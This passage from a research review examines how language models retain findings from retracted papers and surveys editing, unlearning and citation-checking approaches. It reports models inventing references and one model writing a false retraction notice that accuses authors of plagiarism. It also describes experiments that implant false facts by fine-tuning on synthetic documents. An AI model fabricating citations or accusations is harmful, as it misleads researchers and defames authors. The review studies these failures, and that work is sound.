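The probabilities of all possible answers to a question q sum to 1, so training that raises p(new | q) must lower the others, and p(old | q), the largest of them, can fall the most. On a yes-or-no question about the old answer, the competing answers are "yes" and "no". Training on sentences about the new cure doesn't make "no" more probable, so the model still answers "yes".

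A retraction notice helps even less. It usually names no other treatment or result, so it gives the model no alternative to the old answer on the open question. On the yes-or-no question, the notice makes "no" more probable only if it discusses the finding, which some notices don't. The notice may even reinforce the finding, because it repeats the paper's title, and many biomedical titles state the main result.

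An explicit denial would be more useful, but models handle denials unreliably. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not", in this example Madrid. Yoon and colleagues trace these errors to the models suppressing the original answer too weakly. The study tested negation in questions, and negation in training text may have different effects.

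Flatly denying the claim would often be inaccurate. In 2020, an accurate answer about omega-3 fats and COPD would have been that the only randomised trial with those aims contained falsified data, and that the question remained open. A model learns to give that answer most easily from texts that state it directly, but readers have to infer it from the notice.

### Two versions in the same weights

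A model may favour an old fact even though it has also learned the replacement. Hossain and colleagues found this when they tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on changes of office-holder. Starting the question with a date recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. They also copied a model's internal state from a dated question into a single layer as it processed the undated version, which changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. The newer name was therefore stored in the weights, but the models failed to choose it over the older one when the question had no date.

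Such conflicts account for only a small share of the outdated answers. The models favoured the older name 53% to 54% of the time across all 8,746 records, each a change of office-holder taken from Wikidata. Conflicts were most common in Llama 3.1 8B, which could produce the newer name for 66.1% of the records and had a conflict in 10.3% of these. That is about 6.8% of all records, or about an eighth of the cases where it favoured the older name. In the other cases, either it had not learned the newer name well enough or the date didn't help.

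Adding a date to a question helps with names because each name was right for a certain period. The omega-3 trial's data were as false in 2006 as in 2009, so a date helps the model much less with a question about the trial. Mentioning retractions in the question might work better, but most users have no reason to do that. Hossain and colleagues also could not build a detector that reliably found conflicts by itself.

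A model's confidence does not reliably show whether its answer is out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six models on posts and company ownership that had changed since the models' training cutoffs. The models gave outdated answers as confidently as correct ones, and standard methods for detecting uncertainty did little better than chance at identifying which facts had changed. A detector trained for this purpose did much better, using a separate signal inside the models. Since no model can have learned of a change that came after its cutoff, the signal presumably reflects how likely a post was to have changed hands by the year in the question. Retractions don't follow a similar timetable, so such a detector may not work for them.

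### Whether a model can learn to discount a source

Notices might have more effect if a model could learn that text with a certain mark is unreliable, and then absorb less of it. Some evidence suggests that models can do this. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) gave famous people random strings of letters as aliases. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about the aliases and on "definitions" that linked each alias to a person. Every definition began with one of two tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data and the other only for definitions that did not.

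They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. The model used the new definitions more when they had the reliable tag, although nothing in this second stage rewarded it for doing so. Berglund and colleagues found something similar when two sources gave conflicting facts about their chatbots, but they tested only whether models could recall the facts.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small effect that appeared only under certain conditions. A tag that was right only half the time had no effect. When they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, the effect appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

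Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on more realistic documents that asserted false claims. Whether the documents mentioned well-known institutions, invented ones or none made almost no difference to how far the models adopted the claims. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models do favour credible sources when the conflicting texts are in the prompt, but there a model can compare them side by side.

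A retraction would work like one of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags only if the same mark appeared with the finding in every document that repeats it, but a retraction notice is a separate document. Even with such marks, a model might learn to treat "retracted" as a sign of reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned which tag marked reliable text from how well the tagged text agreed with the rest of the data, and a retracted finding agrees with much other text because few citing papers mention the retraction. Developers would also have to add material in which marked findings turn out to lack support.

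Plain wording may not solve this. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the tags with "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly who an alias was, but not when asked about that person's life, such as which country they lived in.

### Deleting or labelling retracted papers

The simplest repair is to delete every paper in a corpus that a retraction database lists, but this leaves the text that cites those papers. For the TIGIT study, 529 citing papers would remain. Deleting those as well might not be enough. Nadkarni and colleagues found that models can learn facts partly from documents that don't state them, though they did not test retracted findings.

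Filtering is better suited to removing a whole subject than a single finding. In *Deep ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data to build safeguards into open-weights models. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge can discard every document on the subject, but someone removing the retracted SIRT2 finding would want to keep the rest of the research on cell death, including most of what the citing papers report.

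Labelling keeps the paper in the corpus and puts a mark in front of it. Two studies show that labels can make pretraining more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models learned faster when each document began with its web address. The models may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or the addresses may only have helped them organise the text regardless of its quality. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with detailed labels, such as fine-grained quality scores, matched ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion. Coarse labels helped less, and a retraction label is very coarse because it has only two possible values.

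These experiments measured general performance. They didn't test whether a model asserts fewer false claims from documents with poor scores, and the labels didn't mark retractions. Developers who try retraction labels should also attach them to sentences that cite the retracted work. They could find these sentences by matching reference lists against a retraction database. That would cover papers that cite the work directly, but not the guidelines and web pages that took the finding from those papers.

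Deletion and labelling also do nothing about retractions that are issued after a developer has assembled the corpus. Correcting for these requires changing a model that has already learned the finding.

### Training on later text

Developers can continue training a finished model on newer documents. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) tests this with claims from papers published before and after a model's cutoff. In computer science, the best methods for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B preserved an average of 85.9% of the old claims and acquired 71.7% of the new ones. Some of these methods put the new paper in the prompt instead of changing the weights. The test only covers adding claims. It counts every old claim the model keeps as a success, so keeping a retracted claim would raise the score.

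Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, did better on facts that change over time. They first trained a model on paraphrases of the new facts, then used preference optimisation, which makes one of two answers to the same question more probable and the other less. The model gave the old or the new fact depending on the period in the question, with an overall accuracy of 98.2%.

This method looks promising for retractions because it can directly make a particular answer less likely. But each pair also needs a preferred answer, and every update in the test supplied one. For a retracted finding, someone would have to write that answer, such as "One trial reported this, but the journal retracted it because the data were falsified."

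Experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest how much text it might take to overwrite a claim. They had a language model write 40,000 documents for each of 24 false facts, in styles such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time. The model generally applied the false facts in related tasks and defended them in debate, except for those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Varied documents made the model much more likely to apply a false fact in related tasks. A false fact typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

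The same method could presumably teach a true account of a retraction, though Slocum and colleagues did not try that. As a rough estimate for all 62,735 retracted papers in Mohasel Arjomandi's count, assuming one finding each and 10,000 documents of 500 tokens per finding:

- text to generate: 62,735 × 10,000 × 500 ≈ 314 billion tokens, about 5% of the amount used to pretrain *Olmo 3*
- cost of generating it, at Slocum and colleagues' rate of $80 for 40,000 documents: 62,735 × $20 ≈ $1.25 million, before any training

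A large developer could afford this. Getting the content right would be much harder, because someone would have to work out which claims each retraction undermines and what other evidence supports them. A mistake would give the model a new false claim that might be just as hard to remove. Slocum and colleagues never implanted more than 40 facts in one model, and tens of thousands at once might interfere with each other.

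Their results also suggest that longer reasoning alone won't remove an inherited claim. They implanted six false facts in Qwen 3 32B and had it reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, which made almost no difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still the implanted 450°F. However, a claim inherited from a few hundred citing papers may be less firmly fixed than one implanted with 40,000 documents.

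### Editing and unlearning single facts

Knowledge editing changes only the weights most closely associated with a fact. Methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit replace one answer with another, for example 350°F with 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes. When Slocum and colleagues tried AlphaEdit on their false facts, it often changed only one aspect of a fact, and the model didn't use the new version consistently. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that editing methods generally perform far worse on realistic question answering than in the tests their developers normally use.

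Model editing is poorly suited to retractions even when it works. It needs a new answer to replace the old one, which a retraction doesn't supply, and it tends to erase the history. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite a benchmark on which models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the old fact only about 2% of the time when asked about the period in which it was true. A model edited this way might be unable to tell a user what a retracted paper had reported. None of these editing experiments used retracted findings.

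Unlearning methods train a model to stop giving an answer, so they don't need a replacement for it. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested these methods on retracted work in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They took 141 claims from 91 papers in Dolma that journals had retracted after 2024. They wrote several questions about each claim, such as multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and divided them into two sets. They trained models to forget the answers to one set, then tested them on both. If the training had removed the claim itself, scores on both sets should fall.

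The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the retracted claim, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Gradient difference raises the model's error on answers it should forget and lowers it on answers it should keep. Negative preference optimisation treats the old answer as the rejected one in a pair but needs no preferred answer. Paul and colleagues combined it with training on the answers to keep.

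| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before unlearning | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, negative preference | 62.8% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
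| Llama 3 8B, negative preference | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

With gradient difference, OLMo's score fell by 43 percentage points on the questions used for unlearning but only 6 points on the others. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings and leave the claim in place. When they used the other set for unlearning, the effect carried over more to the questions left out. OLMo's score on those questions fell from 87.9% to 54.9%, but its score on claims from other papers, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 87.3% to 68.3%.

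Negative preference optimisation lowered Llama's scores on both sets, but it also considerably reduced its general knowledge and may not have made it forget the claims. When Paul and colleagues used the second set for unlearning, Llama's score on that set fell to 1.8%. A model that had forgotten the claims would have to guess, and should get a quarter to a half of the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions right. A score near zero suggests that Llama had learned to avoid the right option or no longer answered in the required form. If it was avoiding the right option, a user who asked about the finding might get a confident denial, which the retraction doesn't justify.

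Both models are small, and Paul and colleagues did not test methods that target a claim's internal representation, which might work better. But someone who asks about the omega-3 trial by name should learn both what it reported and that *Chest* retracted it. A model that had completely forgotten the finding could not explain what was retracted.

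## What tests of models have found

Researchers have tested language models on retracted papers in three main ways. Some ask a model whether a journal has retracted a paper. Some ask whether the paper's finding is true, without naming the paper. Others ask for studies on a subject and check whether the answer cites retracted ones without a warning. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. Only the second test directly checks for claims that persist through citing papers, and few researchers have used it.

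### Recognising a retracted paper

Thelwall gave three offline models, GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B, the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers and asked directly whether each paper had been retracted. Journals had retracted all 161 well before the models' training cutoffs. GPT OSS identified 29 as retracted (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%).

All three models picked out the same 14 papers. Independent guesses at those rates would overlap on fewer than one paper on average, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But the details the models gave were usually wrong, often including the name of the journal. They seem to have learned that a paper had a problem, but not what the problem was.

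These figures may understate how many retractions the models can recall. The prompt told them to answer "from its title and abstract" and to copy out any retraction notice. When they answered no, they often explained that the text contained no sign of a retraction. A model that takes such a prompt literally will look for a notice in the supplied text, so the test measures its reading rather than its memory. Thelwall noticed these replies and accepts that other prompts might have produced different results. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a prompt that tells the model to rely on what it remembers and lets it answer "I don't know", though this would be easy to do.

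The models rarely reported that an unretracted article had been retracted. Thelwall also tested them on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight MDPI journals. Given titles and abstracts, they wrongly reported a retraction 28 times and answered correctly 48,803 times. Given the full text, they made 55 false reports, some of them elaborate. For one sound article in *Fractal and Fractional*, a model wrote a complete retraction notice that accused the article's authors of copying from three earlier papers.

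An error rate of 0.06% sounds negligible, but retracted papers are rare too. Gracia found about 12,200 of them among the 40 million or so papers in peS2o, or roughly 305 per million. Suppose someone ran the three models over a million such papers, and they recognised retractions at their average rate of 15%:

- correct alarms: 305 × 0.15 ≈ 46
- false alarms: 999,695 × 0.00057 ≈ 570

Only about one in 13 papers flagged as retracted would actually be retracted. The proportion would be higher in a field with many retractions. It would probably be lower for obscure papers, since models are less likely to have learned of their retractions than of the famous ones in the test.

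Chatbots label unretracted papers as retracted much more often when they have an author's name. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions of any researcher in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also classed almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers as retracted.

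The difference between 18% and 4.5% suggests that the chatbots were partly judging papers by their author. At those rates, even a chatbot that found 25 of the 50 retracted papers would wrongly flag about ten others. When Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some gave vaguer answers, calling papers "worth double-checking". Metze considers such answers useless, which seems a little harsh, since anyone who followed the advice would find out the paper's status.

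### Rating papers without being asked about retraction

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 test of whether a model would mention a retraction without being asked. The team chose 217 papers that had received a great deal of online attention. Journals had retracted most of them and had corrected, replaced or attached an expression of concern to most of the others. The team gave GPT-4o mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the research from one star to four, on the scale the UK uses to assess universities. According to Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, they didn't ask about retraction because, Thelwall said, "that's not what a user would do".

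None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an error relevant to one. Almost three-quarters of the papers averaged three stars or more, meaning "internationally excellent" or better. Only eight of the papers drew their first serious public criticism after the model's October 2023 cutoff, so the cutoff explains very little of the result.

When asked to judge the quality of these papers, GPT-4o mini never mentioned the retractions. It may still have had information about them, because a model asked to grade an abstract will mostly discuss the abstract, even if the request is repeated 30 times. For a student choosing which papers to rely on, the omission is as bad as if the model had no such information.

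Models handle retractions much better when the prompt mentions them. Two of the abstracts that Thelwall and colleagues first submitted were retraction notices, and the model gave them averages of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, far below nearly all the other abstracts. The low scores may partly reflect that a notice contains no research to praise. Thelwall's later set of MDPI articles accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and when given the full text, the models answered correctly eight times out of nine.

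In October 2026 Gracia found a similar pattern with corrections to EU laws. Five models saw the original and corrected wording of a passage and chose the corrected one 53% of the time, barely above chance. When labels gave the date of each version and identified one as a corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The labelled test is easy because the label reveals the answer, but without it a model has almost no information for choosing between the versions.

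### Agreeing with a retracted finding

Thelwall and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on the findings themselves. They took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked it ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since those findings might be sound. Two people sorted the 610 answers.

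| What the model said about the claim | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 6.2% |
| Not established as true | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 7.0% |
| False | 1.1% |

The top three rows add up to the two-thirds that the team reports as positive. Without the answers that called a claim only partly true, the share is 53%. The two coders agreed only moderately on how to sort the answers (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

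Thelwall and colleagues did not test similar claims from sound papers, so their results do not show whether the retractions affected the model's answers. If the model had affirmed two-thirds of those claims too, the retractions would have made no difference, whereas a rate of 95% would mean it was already discounting retracted findings considerably. The team also did not test reversed claims, such as "Green coffee extract does not reduce obesity", which would have shown whether the model agrees with whatever it reads. A retracted claim may still be true, and the researchers name only one that is demonstrably false, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The species rests on a single fossil, which proved to be a forgery. The journal retracted the paper in 2012, but the model affirmed the claim more than a decade later.

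The model expressed doubt about five claims in all ten answers. Three of these claims were about COVID-19, on ivermectin, face masks and vaccination. OpenAI may have trained the model to be careful about public health, or the web may contain a lot of text disputing those claims, but neither would make the model more cautious about an obscure trial. The same question sometimes produced conflicting answers. Of the 38 claims that the model called true at least once, it also called five unproven or untrue at least once.

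The unlearning experiments of Paul and colleagues provide a second set of results on findings. The models scored 76% to 88% before unlearning, but these scores do not estimate how often models treat retracted findings as true. The team used OLMo 3 to validate the questions and dropped claims with fewer than two types of question that passed, so OLMo was bound to score high. The screening affected Llama's score less, but it would still favour questions whose wording gives the answer away.

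### Citing retracted papers without a warning

The stem-cell test by Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, is harder to interpret than the paper's title suggests. In early 2025 the team asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 about 93 retracted papers. Each question asked "Which study concludes that...?" and gave the conclusion of one of the papers. The correct answer is therefore the retracted paper, and a model that names it is at fault only if it doesn't mention the retraction.

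ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them (47 in one passage of the article). Grok used retracted papers in 69 answers (53 in one sentence of the article) and mentioned the retraction in 32. So ChatGPT gave no warning in a little over a third of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok gave none in about half. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it made up references in 82 answers, and in all 20 of its answers about unretracted papers. None of the three models called an unretracted paper retracted.

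In Yao and colleagues' study, ChatGPT and Grok recognised retractions far more often than Thelwall's offline models did. They may have been reading retraction labels on web pages. The team attributes the recognition to such labels, and ChatGPT's answers to some questions included links. The team also found its papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", which selects the retractions that are easiest to see. DeepSeek invented titles, which looks more like answering from memory. But the team couldn't tell whether retrieval explains the differences between the models.

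Search tools made for researchers have done no better. In June 2025, according to an excerpt on beSpacific, *MIT Technology Review* asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. Consensus has since added retraction data. Elicit's lower count doesn't necessarily mean it filters out retracted papers, since it may have failed to find them.

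The librarian Aaron Tay had more encouraging results with a famous retracted paper, published in 2020, on mentorship in science. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay describes turning the paper's title into a question for eight tools. Some flagged the retraction, including Ai2 ScholarQA and several "deep research" modes that search the open web. A well-publicised paper is an easy test, however, and Tay went on to try a less well-known one. Tay also points out that no search engine's index can fix the problem of a user uploading a PDF of a retracted paper for the model to read.

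*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of tools. Between June and September 2025, the researchers tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its subject, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked each question twice and counted a tool as handling a paper correctly only if it got all five questions right.

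| Tool | Papers handled correctly (of 15) | Papers cited without warning in overviews or lists (of 15) | Ratings that differed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

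The three research tools scored zero, but they could still have recognised many retractions, because one wrong answer in five fails the whole paper. The overview column is biased in the tools' favour, because a tool passes if it leaves the paper out for any reason. Labenbacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and later added a control group of unretracted papers. The tools found up to 90% of these, but by then they had been updated to newer versions.

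One of the 15 papers is the original PREDIMED report, which its journal retracted and replaced with a version reporting nearly the same result. An overview that gave that finding without a warning would fail the test even though the finding is roughly correct. With so few papers, one or two such cases can change the ranking. Still, the study shows that in mid-2025 none of these free tools could be trusted to flag even the most famous retractions.

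*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a standard score for AI systems that write up research:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ papers cited as support)

The score is 1 minus the fraction of papers cited as support that have been retracted, so a review that relies on 20 papers, one of them retracted, scores 0.95. If a system cites no papers as support, the formula divides by 1 instead of 0, and the system scores 1. The score is easy to calculate from a retraction database, and it rightly doesn't penalise a system for discussing a retraction. But a model that asserts a retracted finding and cites nothing gets a perfect score. So does a model that cites only a review based on the retracted trial. A developer could raise the score by training the model to cite less.

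### Models from late 2026

The newest commercial chatbot in these tests of retracted papers is ChatGPT 5, from the summer of 2025. No systematic test seems to cover the models most people were using by late 2026.

In October 2026 McIntosh and Agrawal reported two anecdotes about ChatGPT. When they asked whether any trustworthy research existed on soy labels and taste, it called Wansink's study "the most directly relevant", described it as peer-reviewed and didn't mention the retraction. When they asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, it recommended the retracted study as the "one authoritative citation". McIntosh and Agrawal don't say which model answered, whether it searched the web or how many other questions they tried. The two answers show that the failure still happens, but not how often.

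Older results may not carry over to current models. Queen and Zou, in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), repeated the tests behind 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimate that 44% of the effects have largely disappeared and another 34% have weakened considerably. Invented citations are among the effects that have largely disappeared, so DeepSeek's 82 made-up references are probably weak evidence about its successors.

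Models may improve more slowly at applying a retraction to a general question, because doing so takes two steps of recall. Queen and Zou list two-step questions among the weaknesses that have shrunk but persist. Tools that search should improve faster, because they depend on the quality of their retraction data, which a company can fix without training a new model.

### What none of the tests isolates

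None of these tests can show whether a model learned a finding from the retracted paper or from papers that cite it. Most use famous papers, whose findings the model could have learned from the paper, its abstract, news stories or citing papers. Several also put the title and abstract in the prompt. Paul and colleagues took their claims from papers that are themselves in Dolma. A model that affirms such a claim may also be guessing from the wording, because a plausible hypothesis sounds much the same whether or not its data were real.

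Gracia came closest to tracing wrong answers to particular training data, though the test used laws rather than research findings. It compared a general model with a version trained further on a legal dataset, which contains many EU laws in their uncorrected form. If the dataset had taught the legal model those errors, that model should have preferred the uncorrected wording more often than the general model did. The legal model preferred it in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference well within chance. The general model may already have learned the same laws from the web, in which case the extra training would have added little. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that an error in a corpus is the source of the same error in an answer.

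The most direct way to find out is to change the corpus. Nadkarni and colleagues did this for ordinary facts, by replacing documents and retraining. A similar experiment on retracted findings would need to remove the paper and the citing text separately:

| | Citing text kept | Citing text removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Retracted paper kept** | E₁₁ | E₁₀ |
| **Retracted paper removed** | E₀₁ | E₀₀ |

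Here E is the share of findings that the trained model endorses. E₀₁ − E₀₀ is the effect of citing text alone, and E₁₀ − E₀₀ is the effect of the paper alone. E₀₀ is the share that the model endorses by guessing or from related research, when it should have had no chance to learn the findings themselves.

This doesn't require four corpora. Researchers could assign each finding at random to one of the four conditions and train a single model on the result. With 400 findings, each condition would have 100. If the model endorsed 40% of the findings in one condition and 60% in another, the standard error of the difference would be

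√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.07

so the experiment would detect a gap that large about four times in five. Training four models and rotating the findings through the conditions would give a more precise answer, because each finding could then serve as its own control.

There should be enough findings to choose from. Of the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, 27% (more than 3,000) have notices that cite errors or unreliable results. The researchers would need those with one clear finding, a fair number of citing papers in the corpus, and little independent support, because the model could learn a well-supported finding from sound research.

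Finding the citing text would take most of the effort. peS2o keeps almost no reference lists (Gracia found a references section in 3 of 3,001 papers), so the links would have to come from an outside index such as OpenAlex. The team would then have to locate the sentences that state the finding and replace them with others on the same subject, leaving the rest of each paper unchanged. Web pages that repeat the finding without a reference would need a separate search by meaning. Any pages that search missed would raise E₀₀ and make both effects look smaller, so the team should check a sample by hand before concluding that citing text has no effect.

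To avoid the flaws of the earlier tests, researchers should ask about each finding without naming the paper and with web access turned off. They should also ask about the reversed finding and subtract one rate of agreement from the other, so that a model that agrees with everything scores zero. They should ask about the paper's status in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't reveal the retraction.

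If E₀₁ were close to E₁₁, deleting retracted papers from training data would achieve almost nothing, and developers would have to deal with the citing text. If it were close to E₀₀, deletion would work, and the citing papers would matter much less than one would expect from how many there are. With more findings, researchers could also separate papers that cite the retracted work directly from documents further along the citation chain, or add a retraction label beside every citation to see whether that changes the models' answers. The main limitation is that most research groups can afford to train only small models, which retain fewer facts than commercial ones.

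A rougher version of this test needs no training. Gracia looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o and found about a third of them, so about 26,000 are apparently absent. Many of these must have citing papers in the collection. Researchers could question an existing OLMo model about findings from the absent and present papers, matched by field, age and number of citing passages. They would first have to search the rest of the training corpus for copies, since a paper missing from peS2o may have its abstract on a publisher's web page. The absent papers may also differ in other ways, such as being behind a paywall, because they weren't chosen at random.

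## Looking up cited papers in retraction databases

Language models recall too few retractions to be relied on for this. A program can look up each paper that a model cites in a retraction database and add a warning about any retracted paper before the user sees the answer. This needs no retraining and can catch a retraction that a journal announced last week. But every step of the lookup can fail, and most failures look the same to the user because the program reports nothing.

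### A status check, step by step

Suppose a model drafts a paragraph about COPD and cites the omega-3 trial that *Chest* retracted in 2008. A program that checks citations against a retraction database first has to find the reference in the draft. This is easy if the model supplies a reference list, but much harder if it writes only that "a 2005 trial" found a benefit. If the model cites nothing, or cites only a review that relied on the trial, the program has no retracted paper to look up.

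The program then turns the reference into an identifier, either a DOI or the number PubMed gives each record. DOIs work well. Mohasel Arjomandi checked a random sample of 300 papers matched by DOI between the Retraction Watch database and a citation index, and the titles agreed for all 292 papers that had a title in the index. PubMed numbers are a little less reliable, because some retraction records share a number with another record (McCumber, 2025, *Data for Appendix 7 PMID Duplication in the Union List*).

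If a reference has no identifier, the program has to search by title, which is less reliable. When Gracia matched retracted papers to peS2o by title and year, about 3% of the matches led to a different publication of the same work. A status check could likewise find a preprint that has no retraction notice. Models can also attach a real DOI to the wrong title, and the program would then check the paper with that DOI instead of the one named in the draft. The program can catch this by comparing the title in the database with the title in the draft.

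The program can use an identifier to query a database. Since January 2025, Crossref has included Retraction Watch's data in its API, the interface programs use to request records. According to Crossref, the record of a retraction notice gives the retracted paper's DOI and the notice's type, date and source, which is either the publisher or Retraction Watch. The same retraction can appear twice, once from each source. The reason for the retraction is in a separate Retraction Watch file, which is updated on working days, and the record includes a number for looking it up there.

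An empty query result means only that the database has no notice under that identifier. The paper may still have been retracted, so the program should display "no notice found" rather than "not retracted".

A program that finds a notice must also read it correctly. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a comparison of the main retraction databases, found 34 notice types in Crossref's records, although Crossref's rules allow only 12. The extra types include "retration", "retracion" and "this_is_some_update_23". They affect only 365 of 475,593 records, but one of the misspellings is in the record for an Elsevier paper whose title begins with the word "RETRACTED". A program that looked only for the type "retraction" would miss it. Even when the type is clear, the reason for the notice can be hard to interpret because some notices use euphemisms.

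The last step is to warn the user or change the draft. For the original PREDIMED report, the program could instead cite the corrected version that the journal published in 2018. The omega-3 trial has no corrected version, so the program should either drop the claim or explain that the trial's data were falsified. The worst response is to delete the reference and keep the sentence, because nobody could then check the claim again.

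### Where the data come from

Four sources supply most of the data for these checks:

| Source | Who records the notice | Separates retractions from corrections | Gives the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | Its own staff, by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Crossref update records | Publishers | Yes | No |
| PubMed | National Library of Medicine, using journals' data | Yes | Only in the linked notice |
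| OpenAlex | Other databases, mainly Crossref | No, it has one true-or-false field | No |

Retraction Watch has the most detailed database, but its cofounder Ivan Oransky avoids calling it comprehensive. In MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), he explains that an accurate list takes manual work and that nobody has the resources for a complete one. RetractBASE, another open database, has more than 130,000 records, about twice as many as Retraction Watch, according to its *2025 Annual report*. At least part of the difference is because RetractBASE also covers withdrawn papers.

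NISO's recommended practice, published in June 2024, is meant to make such records consistent. It covers how publishers should create the metadata for a retraction, pass it to other databases and display it to readers. According to Retraction Watch's *How you can help improve the visibility of retractions* (2024), 26 people from publishers, libraries, aggregators and other organisations spent two years on it. But the NISO text makes every element optional, and it covers only retractions, removals and expressions of concern, so a publisher could follow all of it and still handle ordinary corrections badly.

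In about a quarter of the retraction records that Tesseract Academy found in Crossref, the publisher had registered the retraction notice under the same DOI as the retracted paper. Nobody can cite such a notice separately, and a program that follows the DOI may not find a document that explains the retraction.

### How far the databases agree

Tesseract Academy compared Retraction Watch, Crossref, OpenAlex and Europe PMC, an index of life-science papers, in August 2026. At least one of them listed 137,243 DOIs as retracted, and all four agreed on only 26,407, or 19%. This overstates the disagreement about papers, because 40,430 of the DOIs belong to retraction notices that OpenAlex had marked as retracted papers. Leaving those out gives

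26,407 / (137,243 − 40,430) ≈ 27%

Europe PMC also can't be expected to list a retracted engineering paper. Some of what remains is therefore a difference in coverage.

The comparison between Retraction Watch and Crossref is more useful to someone building a checker. Retraction Watch listed 60,247 retracted papers and Crossref 78,907, with 58,449 in both. A program that used only Crossref would miss 3% of the papers in Retraction Watch, and one that used only Retraction Watch would miss 26% of those in Crossref. Both figures are uncertain because Crossref's records now include copies of Retraction Watch's. If Tesseract Academy counted those copies, the publishers' own records must overlap less with Retraction Watch than these figures suggest. Some of the 20,458 DOIs found only in Crossref may be notices rather than retracted papers. Tesseract Academy cites a study by Jodi Schneider and colleagues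 in which 661 of 925 sampled DOIs were notices that Crossref had indexed as retracted papers.

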